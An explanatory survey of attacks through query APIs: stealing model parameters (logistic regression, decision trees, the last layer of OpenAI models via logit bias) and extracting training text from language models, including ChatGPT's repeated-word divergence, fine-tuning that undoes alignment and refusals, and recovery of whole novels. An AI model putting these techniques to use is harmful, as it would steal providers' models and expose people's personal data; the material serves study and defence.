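# Query APIs as an Attack Surface: Stealing Models and Extracting Training Data

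## What a query API exposes, and the first theft of models through one in 2016

Many companies that train AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access. A customer's program sends inputs to the model and receives outputs through a query API (application programming interface), usually for a fee per request. Owners have an investment to protect, because training takes data, expertise and computing power (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, 2023). According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), the law treats models as trade secrets, and a model loses that protection if it leaks. The training data may also be confidential, as medical records are.

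Customers have black-box access, meaning they see inputs and outputs but not the parameters, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The API is still part of the attack surface, the points where an outsider can interact with a system and try to misuse it. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes points where an attacker can try to "extract data from" a system. Permitted queries qualify because every answer carries some information about the model. Copying a model doesn't require a break-in, only what Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls "legitimate API access".

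In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to recover a model's parameters or build a copy that behaves like it. In training data extraction, the attacker recovers pieces of the model's training data. NIST (2025) classifies the first as an attack on model privacy and the second as an attack on data privacy.

How much an answer gives away depends on its form. A typical classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

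pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some APIs return only the most probable label, while others also return its probability, called the confidence value. Language models use softmax to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

### Solving for the parameters

A little work on copying classifiers through queries dates from 2005, but most of the literature that Oliynyk and colleagues survey appeared from 2016 onwards. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the prediction services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, had begun to sell. These services trained a classifier on a table of data that the customer uploaded, then used it to answer queries. Google and BigML also let the customer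 charge other people for predictions. All four services returned high-precision confidence values along with the labels.

Tramèr and colleagues saw three motives for stealing such a model. The simplest is to avoid fees. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and a user who expected to make many predictions could pay for a few, rebuild the model and run the copy for free. That would also hurt a provider that charges little for training and recovers the cost from later queries. The second motive is to extract private training data, because attacks that reconstruct it often work better when the attacker has the model's parameters. The third is evasion. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can study it and write messages that get through.

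The researchers measured a copy's disagreement with the target in two ways. Test error is the share of real inputs, held back from training, on which the two models disagree, so it reflects the inputs that the target would normally receive. Uniform error is the share of disagreements on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values, 10,000 of them in most experiments. Both measure fidelity, meaning how closely the copy matches the target's outputs, including its mistakes, so a copy that corrected those mistakes would score worse despite being more accurate.

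The easiest target is logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes that every service under review supported. It takes an input x made up of d numbers (the features), multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Anyone can undo the squeezing by taking the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal w·x + b exactly. The attacker chose x and received p from the API, so each query yields one linear equation whose only unknowns are the d weights and b. With d + 1 independent queries, the attacker has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for the weights and b.

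Take a model with two features, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, none of which the attacker knows. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Confidence value | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The top row gives b, and subtracting b from the other two log-odds gives the weights.

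Tramèr and colleagues trained models of this type on six data sets and extracted all six, and the copies showed no disagreement with the originals on either measure. The attacks needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform. None of the queries depended on an earlier answer, so an attacker could send them all in one batch. The price depends only on the number of features, so training on more records does not make a model more expensive to steal.

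With more than two classes, each query returns a probability for every class and so gives several equations, but softmax makes them non-linear and no formula solves them. The attacker instead fits a copy numerically, adjusting its parameters until its probabilities match those the API returned. For softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, there is a single best fit, and this method reliably finds it. The researchers tested the attack on a model with 530 parameters that predicted one of five classes from census records (the public Adult data set). Their copy matched the model on every tested input after 530 queries, and on 99.96% of the test data after 265.

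The same method works less reliably on small neural networks, because the search can settle on a wrong answer that fits the equations fairly well. Using more queries than unknowns largely fixes this. On the same census task, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with it on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of random ones. With 11,125 queries, five for each unknown, agreement rose to 99.96% on test inputs and 99.99% on random ones, and the computation took about a minute and a half on an ordinary laptop.

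These attacks assume that the attacker knows what type of model is behind the API. The documentation often gives the type. If it doesn't, the attacker can collect one set of answers, fit several types of model to it and keep the copy that agrees best with the original. A wrong guess makes the attack less efficient, though. When the researchers fitted a large neural network to the 530-parameter model, they used ten times as many queries and got 99.5% agreement.

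### Finding the paths of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees, the only type of model BigML offered at first. A decision tree routes an input through a series of tests (is the size above 40? is the colour red?) until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a label and a confidence value. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same value, so there is no smooth formula to invert. Tramèr and colleagues realised that they could use the value to tell leaves apart, because two inputs that get different labels or confidence values must have reached different leaves.

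Suppose a tree sorts items by colour and by size on a scale from 0 to 100. The attacker queries a red item of size 50 and notes the result. Changing only the size to 0, and then to 100, gives different results, so the tree must split on size both below and above 50. The attacker repeatedly halves each gap to find the splits, at 40 and 60, then changes the colour while keeping the size fixed to see which colours lead to other leaves. The attacker now knows the exact conditions for reaching the first leaf and has inputs that reach others. Repeating the procedure from each of those inputs, the attacker continues until no new leaves appear.

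BigML's service made the job easier by accepting queries with features left blank. Such a query stops at the first point in the tree that tests a missing feature, and the response gives the value at that point and names the feature. An attacker can therefore start at the top with an empty query and map the tree layer by layer. The researchers tried both methods on trees that BigML customers had made public, simulating the API on their own machines. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on US tax records, leaving features blank cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

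Different leaves can share the same label and confidence, which makes them hard to tell apart. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The leaf-by-leaf method missed much of this tree, and its copy agreed with the original on 92.45% of test inputs. The top-down method still reached 100% agreement.

Newer kinds of output leak more. Some services now return counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change to the input would have altered the decision. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), an attack that exploits these explanations recovers trees exactly, and in many settings it needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. Confidence values remain useful to attackers too. In the experiments in *TrEEStealer* (2026), they significantly improved the accuracy and efficiency of tree extraction.

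### Tests on live services, and the digits that leaked

Tramèr and colleagues then tested their attacks on the real services, targeting models in their own accounts. On Amazon they extracted a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and one that predicted income from census records with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. At Amazon's prices the two attacks cost $0.07 and $0.15. On BigML they extracted a decision tree that rated loan applicants with 1,150 queries and the steak tree with 4,013. These attacks took about ten and thirty-five minutes respectively, because BigML answered more slowly. All four copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The researchers told the affected companies in February 2016.

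The census model on Amazon needed an extra step. By default, Amazon sorted numeric features such as age into bins before passing them to the model. It chose the bin boundaries from the training data and did not disclose them. The researchers found the boundaries by changing one feature at a time in small steps until the confidence value jumped. Amazon also treated a missing feature as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in produced an equation with few unknowns. The boundaries also leaked a little information about how the private training data were distributed.

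The interface in these tests was realistic, but the models were less so. They were small, and the researchers had trained them on public data. The researchers also knew the input format, as a paying customer normally would. The tests show that nothing in the live services, whether undocumented processing of the inputs or limits on use, prevented the attacks.

Stealing a model's parameters can also mean stealing its training data. This is true of kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model that scores an input by its similarity to training examples stored among its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits and used its answers to set up 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. Their search started from random noise and converged on images in which individual training digits were recognisable. When they attacked a model built on 1,257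 images while solving for only ten, they recovered something like the average digit of each class. No provider offered this type of model at the time, so the result was mainly a warning about design.

Tramèr and colleagues found a more practical link between stealing a model and recovering its training data in face recognition. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a classifier trained on photographs of 40 people, using about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the classifier with 41,216 queries, then ran the reconstruction on their own copy and recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries.

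### Withholding the confidence values

Since the attacks use confidence values, the obvious defence is to return only the label. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Amazon's confidence values in 2016 had 16 significant digits, enough to hold about 50 bits. This difference explains why returning only labels slows an attacker down, but it doesn't determine how many queries an attack needs.

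Tramèr and colleagues tried several ways around the defence. For two-class linear models, they used a method Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published in 2005. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and keeps halving the distance between them to find almost exactly where the label flips. That point lies on the boundary between the classes, where w·x + b = 0, and enough such points determine the boundary. For other models, the researchers trained a copy on a first round of labels, queried the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained it on the labels they got back. The table gives average query counts.

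| Target | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (full agreement) | 2,050 (near-exact boundary) |
| Softmax regression | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.16% on test data) |

So the defence multiplied the number of queries needed to steal the simpler models by 50 to 100, but did not stop the theft. An attacker could still copy a two-class linear model with 99% agreement using 827 queries. The defence protected neural networks better. Choosing queries cleverly gave little advantage over choosing them at random, and the researchers were unsure that a thief would save any money compared with an honest customer. They did not test label-only attacks on decision trees.

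Rounding is a milder form of the same defence and offers weak protection. In the worked example above, confidence values rounded to two decimal places (0.62, 0.92 and 0.38) would still give the attacker weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on the extraction of softmax models, and that even at two places the attack beat the label-only methods by a wide margin. Rounding protected decision trees better, because it can give different leaves the same confidence value, and the attack uses those values to tell leaves apart. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training record can influence a model, addresses a different problem. A model that ignores its data and sets every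 weight to zero is perfectly private in this sense, but an attacker can still extract its weights.

Both defences withhold information from honest customers, who may want to know how sure a model is, and providers seem to have been slow to adopt them. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that, seven years later, commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese face-recognition service Face++ still returned exact confidence values for every class. Google's service for recognising emotions in faces used five verbal grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When the researchers imposed similarly coarse grades on the other services' answers, the fidelity of their copies fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points for Amazon and barely changed for Face++. They also examined records of answers from 2020 to 2022 and found no clear sign that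 providers had added defences against extraction.

Attackers have meanwhile learned to do more with labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that every earlier study of image classifiers that compared labels with probabilities found that probabilities produce better copies. Yet the paper's own attacks used only labels and at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the number of images in the target's training set. With artificial images as queries, they matched attacks that had needed about a hundred times as many queries. When the 2016 paper won a Test of Time award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, its co-author Thomas Ristenpart told the University of Toronto that making interfaces harder to exploit was an ongoing challenge (*Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*).

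### Why large networks stayed out of reach

The 2016 attacks did not by themselves threaten large neural networks. The networks in the experiments had a single hidden layer and no more than 2,225 unknown parameters. At the same five queries per parameter, a network with a billion parameters would need five billion queries, and the attacker's search for the parameter values could get stuck on far more wrong answers.

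Theoretical results also gave owners some reassurance. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2019) described networks that can be copied faithfully only with a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of layers. It also proved that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard (in general, infeasible for large cases), even when both sets of parameters are known. NIST cites this work for a stronger claim, that exact extraction is impossible and that extracting a functionally equivalent model is itself NP-hard. That claim is too reassuring for the owner of a particular network, because the proofs concern the worst case, including networks designed to be difficult. Researchers have since recovered the parameters of networks deeper than those of 2016. Most of these attacks needed raw numerical outputs,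 and their inventors regarded returning only labels as a defence until *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) challenged that view. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues the work on label-only extraction, for an attacker who already knows the number and size of the layers.

An attacker can also train a copy on the target's answers without trying to recover its parameters. The number of queries then depends on how hard the task is and how close a match the attacker wants, and much less on the target's size. The copy matches the target less closely than one built from recovered parameters. On one set of facial expressions, with about 12,000 queries, Liang and colleagues trained copies that agreed with Microsoft's commercial service on about 84% of test images and with Amazon's on about 64%. These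 rates are far below the perfect agreement achieved in 2016, but the attack required no knowledge of the models behind the APIs.

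## Recovering training text from language models, from GPT-2 in 2020 to whole books in 2026

A language model learns by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Unlike the kernel model that leaked its training digits in 2016, it does not keep a list of training examples among its parameters. Until about 2020, many researchers assumed that language models learned general patterns and almost no exact wording. They assumed this because most known privacy attacks exploited overfitting, which means doing much better on training data than on new data, and large language models showed little of it. Developers trained these models on vast collections of text for only a few passes, which limited overfitting.

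Researchers measure overfitting as an average, which can hide the memorisation of a few documents. Training lowers a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. If a model can recite 100 of its million training documents and has learned the rest only in general terms, its average loss falls by about 0.01%, too little to notice, yet those 100 documents are exposed. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on new text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that it had still memorised hundreds of passages well enough to reproduce them verbatim.

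### Generating text and ranking it

The attack generates a great many samples, then ranks them by how likely each is to be memorised. Carlini and colleagues chose the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, because its training text came from public web pages and extracting it would do little harm. OpenAI had not released the data set, so the researchers could not look up the training text. They used only the text and probabilities that a customer might get from an API.

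They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave GPT-2 no opening text, which produced many duplicates, including several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. For the second, they raised the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, to make the token probabilities more even. They lowered it to normal over the first 20 tokens, so that the samples began in varied ways but the model could still continue a memorised passage. For the third, they began each sample with five to ten tokens of web text.

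The simplest ranking uses perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If every token has probability 0.01, the perplexity is 100. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but GPT-2 also assigned low perplexity to other predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and a short sentence repeated many times. When the researchers checked 100 highly ranked samples from the first set, only 9 contained memorised text.

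Comparing GPT-2 with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, gave much better results. Zlib replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so a sentence repeated fifty times shrinks to a small fraction of its size, while a news report or a random identifier stays fairly long. The researchers divided the logarithm of each text's perplexity by its compressed size. Repetitive text scores low on both, so its ratio does not stand out. A text that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot compress much gets a very low ratio, most likely because GPT-2 has seen it before. The researchers also tried four other rankings. Two compared GPT-2 with smaller versions of itself, one compared each text with its lowercase version, and one used each text's least surprising stretch of 50 tokens.

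The researchers combined three sets of generated text with six ways of ranking it, which gave 18 combinations. They took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each, searched for all 1,800 on Google, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised. The best combination used text prompted with openings from web pages and ranked with zlib compression, and 67% of its samples were memorised. Many of the 604 were news stories, error logs or licences, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One random string of 87 characters came from a single training document, where it appeared ten times.

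The 604 passages are a minimum, since the researchers examined only 1,800 of 600,000 samples and the wording of a prompt affects how much text the model reproduces. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159".

Larger models leaked more training text. One training document listed Reddit links, each repeated a different number of times. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none until the researchers gave it part of a link.

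### ChatGPT and the repeated word

Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguished two kinds of memorisation. A text is extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model completes it when given its true opening, a test that requires already having the text. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorise about 1% of their training data, but the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. The paper found that most of the gap arose because attacks were already producing far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand.

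Nasr and colleagues automated the check. They merged four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text and indexed it for fast searching. They counted an output as memorised if 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, appeared verbatim in that text. To choose this length, they looked for overlaps among news articles written after the data sets were collected, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled the figure. The check misses much of the memorised text because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT's training data contained. In a sample of 494 ChatGPT outputs, the researchers identified 70 as memorised using the index and 150 by searching the web manually.

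ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) looked safe at first. It had undergone alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. When the researchers prompted it with random scraps of web text, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to memorised sequences, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model that followed instructions but was not trained for conversation.

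The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data, and the model emitted training text about 150 times as often as before. For $200, the researchers extracted over 10,000 distinct examples, the longest more than 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 generations they tested for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays.

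A further experiment tested whether alignment training had erased memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest strings that ChatGPT had leaked, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked both ChatGPT and the related instruction-following model to supply them. ChatGPT gave the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and the other model in 75%. ChatGPT had already produced all of these strings, so they had to be stored in its parameters. It failed to complete most of them because alignment training had changed how it responded to an ordinary prompt. An auditor using the usual test of discoverable memorisation would therefore have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had memorised almost nothing.

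Nobody has established why repetition had this effect. Nasr and colleagues conjecture that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents during training, which a model learns to treat as a signal to ignore the preceding text. They found some support for this in Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, where the internal signal for a repeated token came to resemble the signal for the start of a text. But LLaMA leaked no training data when it diverged, so the conjecture can explain at most why a model drops its task, not why it outputs training data. They speculate that ChatGPT had memorised so much because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times.

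The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since patched this attack. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), raises the number of examples recovered for the same $200 to 27,171. It also tests other models, which were mostly not vulnerable to the repeated-word attack. The attack did not work on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the researchers recovered text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. All 12 open models tested also diverged, but they almost never produced training text.

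Fine-tuning was a more general weakness. OpenAI's API lets customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples, and the 2025 paper used this service to turn chat models back into text completers. The share of memorised tokens in the output rose from under 0.1% to about 17% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.6% to about 11% for GPT-4. The researchers counted only text that was absent from their own examples, so it must have come from OpenAI's earlier training. The attack requires changing the model as well as querying it, but it cost only $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues expect it to be harder to patch without significant changes to fine-tuning services.

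### Whole books

These attacks mostly recovered scattered fragments. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract complete novels. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the first sentence or so of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

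| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request as it stood.

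This novel was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, most of them chosen because an open model had already memorised them heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Only Claude produced nearly complete books: this one, George Orwell's *1984* and two in the public domain. The figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue it.

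The attacker also has to know which book to ask for and how it begins. This would hinder someone searching for unknown secrets, but not someone who wants a free copy of a famous novel or evidence for a lawsuit. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

All four are 2025 models, and follow-up work in 2026 has not used newer ones. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave it summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. By their count, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make them reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

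A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of the ChatGPT and book studies above, rejects that count in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), objecting that it includes matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is about 37. The measure also pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, so a stock phrase that appears once in thousands of outputs counts as recovered wherever it occurs in the book. The summaries may also reveal some of the wording. Cooper adds that the criticized study lacks control experiments, but its current version reports two, and they put the level expected by chance well below the results. GPT-4o without fine-tuning, given the same kind of prompts, averaged about 7%.

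The paper's own breakdown supports much of the criticism. In the tests on other authors' books, the measure covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or about 3% of the average book, lay in matches longer than 50 words. The evidence is much stronger for some titles. Long matches in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine. Liu and colleagues also compared the public raw and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The raw model reproduced a great deal of text and the instruction-trained model very little, but fine-tuning the instruction-trained model brought most of it back. This fits the earlier finding that alignment training hides memorised text.

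### Memorised, extractable, or merely predictable

Part of this dispute is about definitions. A capable model can guess some text it has never seen, so a match shows memorisation only if the model is unlikely to have guessed it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often models guess correctly by running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. They tested Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were therefore false positives.

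The comparison can also reveal memorised text that no attacker could realistically obtain. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, the probability threshold separating memorised 50-token passages from lucky guesses was as low as 10⁻²⁷. An attacker could sample for a lifetime without seeing a passage slightly above that threshold, even though it is memorised. Cooper and colleagues would therefore call a text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

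In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music collecting society, a German court held that text memorised in a model and text extracted from it can each be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

GEMA won again in July 2026, when the Munich regional court ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court also treated memorisation inside the model as reproduction, which *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) notes contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. In the United States, judges in two cases have found that training can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction. The size of the extraction figures therefore matters, and Cooper went public because plaintiffs wanted to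 cite the disputed ones.

### Defences

Withholding probabilities, the obvious defence in 2016, does little to prevent training-data extraction, because the attacker wants the text itself. Ahmed and colleagues received only text from the four APIs.

Developers can act earlier by removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated text most readily, as the Reddit links showed. GPT-2's developers had already removed duplicate documents, but not text repeated within a document. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained with and without duplicates. For the larger size, they estimated about 6.76 million extractable sequences either way, which they attribute to coarse filtering. Finer filtering might do better, but it could still miss many copies and quotations of a famous novel because they differ slightly from one another.

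Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, but it slows training and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare material. Carlini and colleagues noted that it is also hard to decide what counts as a single training record in web data. If the guarantee covers a single web page and someone's phone number appears on twenty, that number is much less protected. Labelling all the text by the person it concerns would solve this, but scraped data have no such labels.

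Refusals make memorised text harder to extract, but they don't remove it from the model. GPT-4.1 scored so low because it stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. When the researchers started from the openings of later chapters, they found other memorised passages. If a provider sells fine-tuning, customers can also use it to train the refusals away.

Output filters check text after the model has written it, so they can block a passage even when the model produces it. Google's filter sometimes returned an empty answer instead of a book passage, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to filtering, even after fine-tuning. But Google's filter did not stop Ahmed and colleagues from recovering three-quarters of a novel. A filter that matches output against protected text also needs a list of that text, which a provider can compile more easily for bestselling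 novels than for the phone numbers scattered through its training data.

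## Stealing one layer of a commercial language model, 2024

Extracting training text recovers what a language model has memorised, but not its parameters. By 2023, researchers had developed attacks that recovered a network's parameters, but these attacks depended on features that language models lack.

Most of these attacks targeted networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the network's output is made up of flat pieces. An attacker who moves an input along a line sees the output's slope change wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker measures that change in several directions to work out the unit's weights, and proceeds through the network layer by layer, starting with the first. One such attack recovered a network with 1.2 million parameters, as Shi and Fu (2026) recount in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated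 Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why this approach fails on commercial language models. The inputs are tokens, and an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount to measure a slope. The models contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and usually have smoother units than ReLUs. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network stolen before, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision. The researchers therefore started from the last layer, which is a single matrix multiplication. According to their blog post of the same name, they had found the method in 2020.

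### Counting dimensions

A language model turns a prompt p into a vector g(p) of h numbers. The length h is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to produce the logits:

z = W·g(p)

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary but only h columns. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of W's columns, so these vectors all lie in an h-dimensional subspace, much as points on a tabletop lie in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

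Take a model with three tokens and h = 2, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |
| Third | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4) |

The third logit vector is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, so it adds no new direction. An attacker who sees only the logits can conclude that the model has a width of 2.

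With a real model, the attacker collects more than h logit vectors, stacks them in a matrix Q and computes its singular values. These measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, with zero meaning no spread. In the example, the singular values are about 7.86, 1.48 and 0. Rounding errors turn a real model's zeros into small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in the values.

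Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was off by at most one. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757 because it used only 757 directions at normal precision. The rest showed up only at higher precision. The method still found the width of LLaMA 7B when the model's weights were stored in 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory.

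The same calculation recovers W, but only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. For any invertible matrix G,

W·g(p) = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g(p))

A model with last layer W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·g(p) therefore gives the same logits. In the example, doubling every entry of W and halving every hidden vector would not change any output a customer sees. The attacker obtains W·G without knowing G. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attack using only the logits can determine W exactly in a standard transformer, the design behind almost all language models.

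### Getting the logits out

No commercial API known to the researchers returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Customers use this option, called logit bias, to ban words or restrict a model to certain answers. By combining the two features, an attacker could work out every logit relative to the others.

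Let R be the most likely token for some prompt, and i a token too unlikely to appear in the top five. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five alongside R. A log-probability is a logit minus a term S that is the same for every token in that answer, so the API returns

y_R = z_R − S and y_i = z_i + B − S

Subtracting one from the other removes S and gives the difference between the original logits:

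z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose R has a logit of 3, token i has a logit of −4 and the attacker chooses B = 10. If the other tokens are negligible, the API returns log-probabilities of about −3.05 for R and −0.05 for i. Subtracting the second from the first gives −3, and adding B gives 7, the true gap between the two logits.

Each query can compare four tokens with R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width h needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens per prompt, which takes far fewer queries. The researchers also reduced the number of queries by biasing one token so strongly that the model kept repeating it. Each repetition lengthened the text and so acted as a new prompt, for which the API returned another set of log-probabilities.

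### The stolen layer

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They extracted the entire last layer of two of them for under $20 in total.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
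| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. To keep the weights secure, the researchers tried to extract the last layers of only two of the five models, ada and babbage. They compared the stolen matrices with the real ones after choosing the best-fitting G. The typical error per weight was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in their tests on open models.

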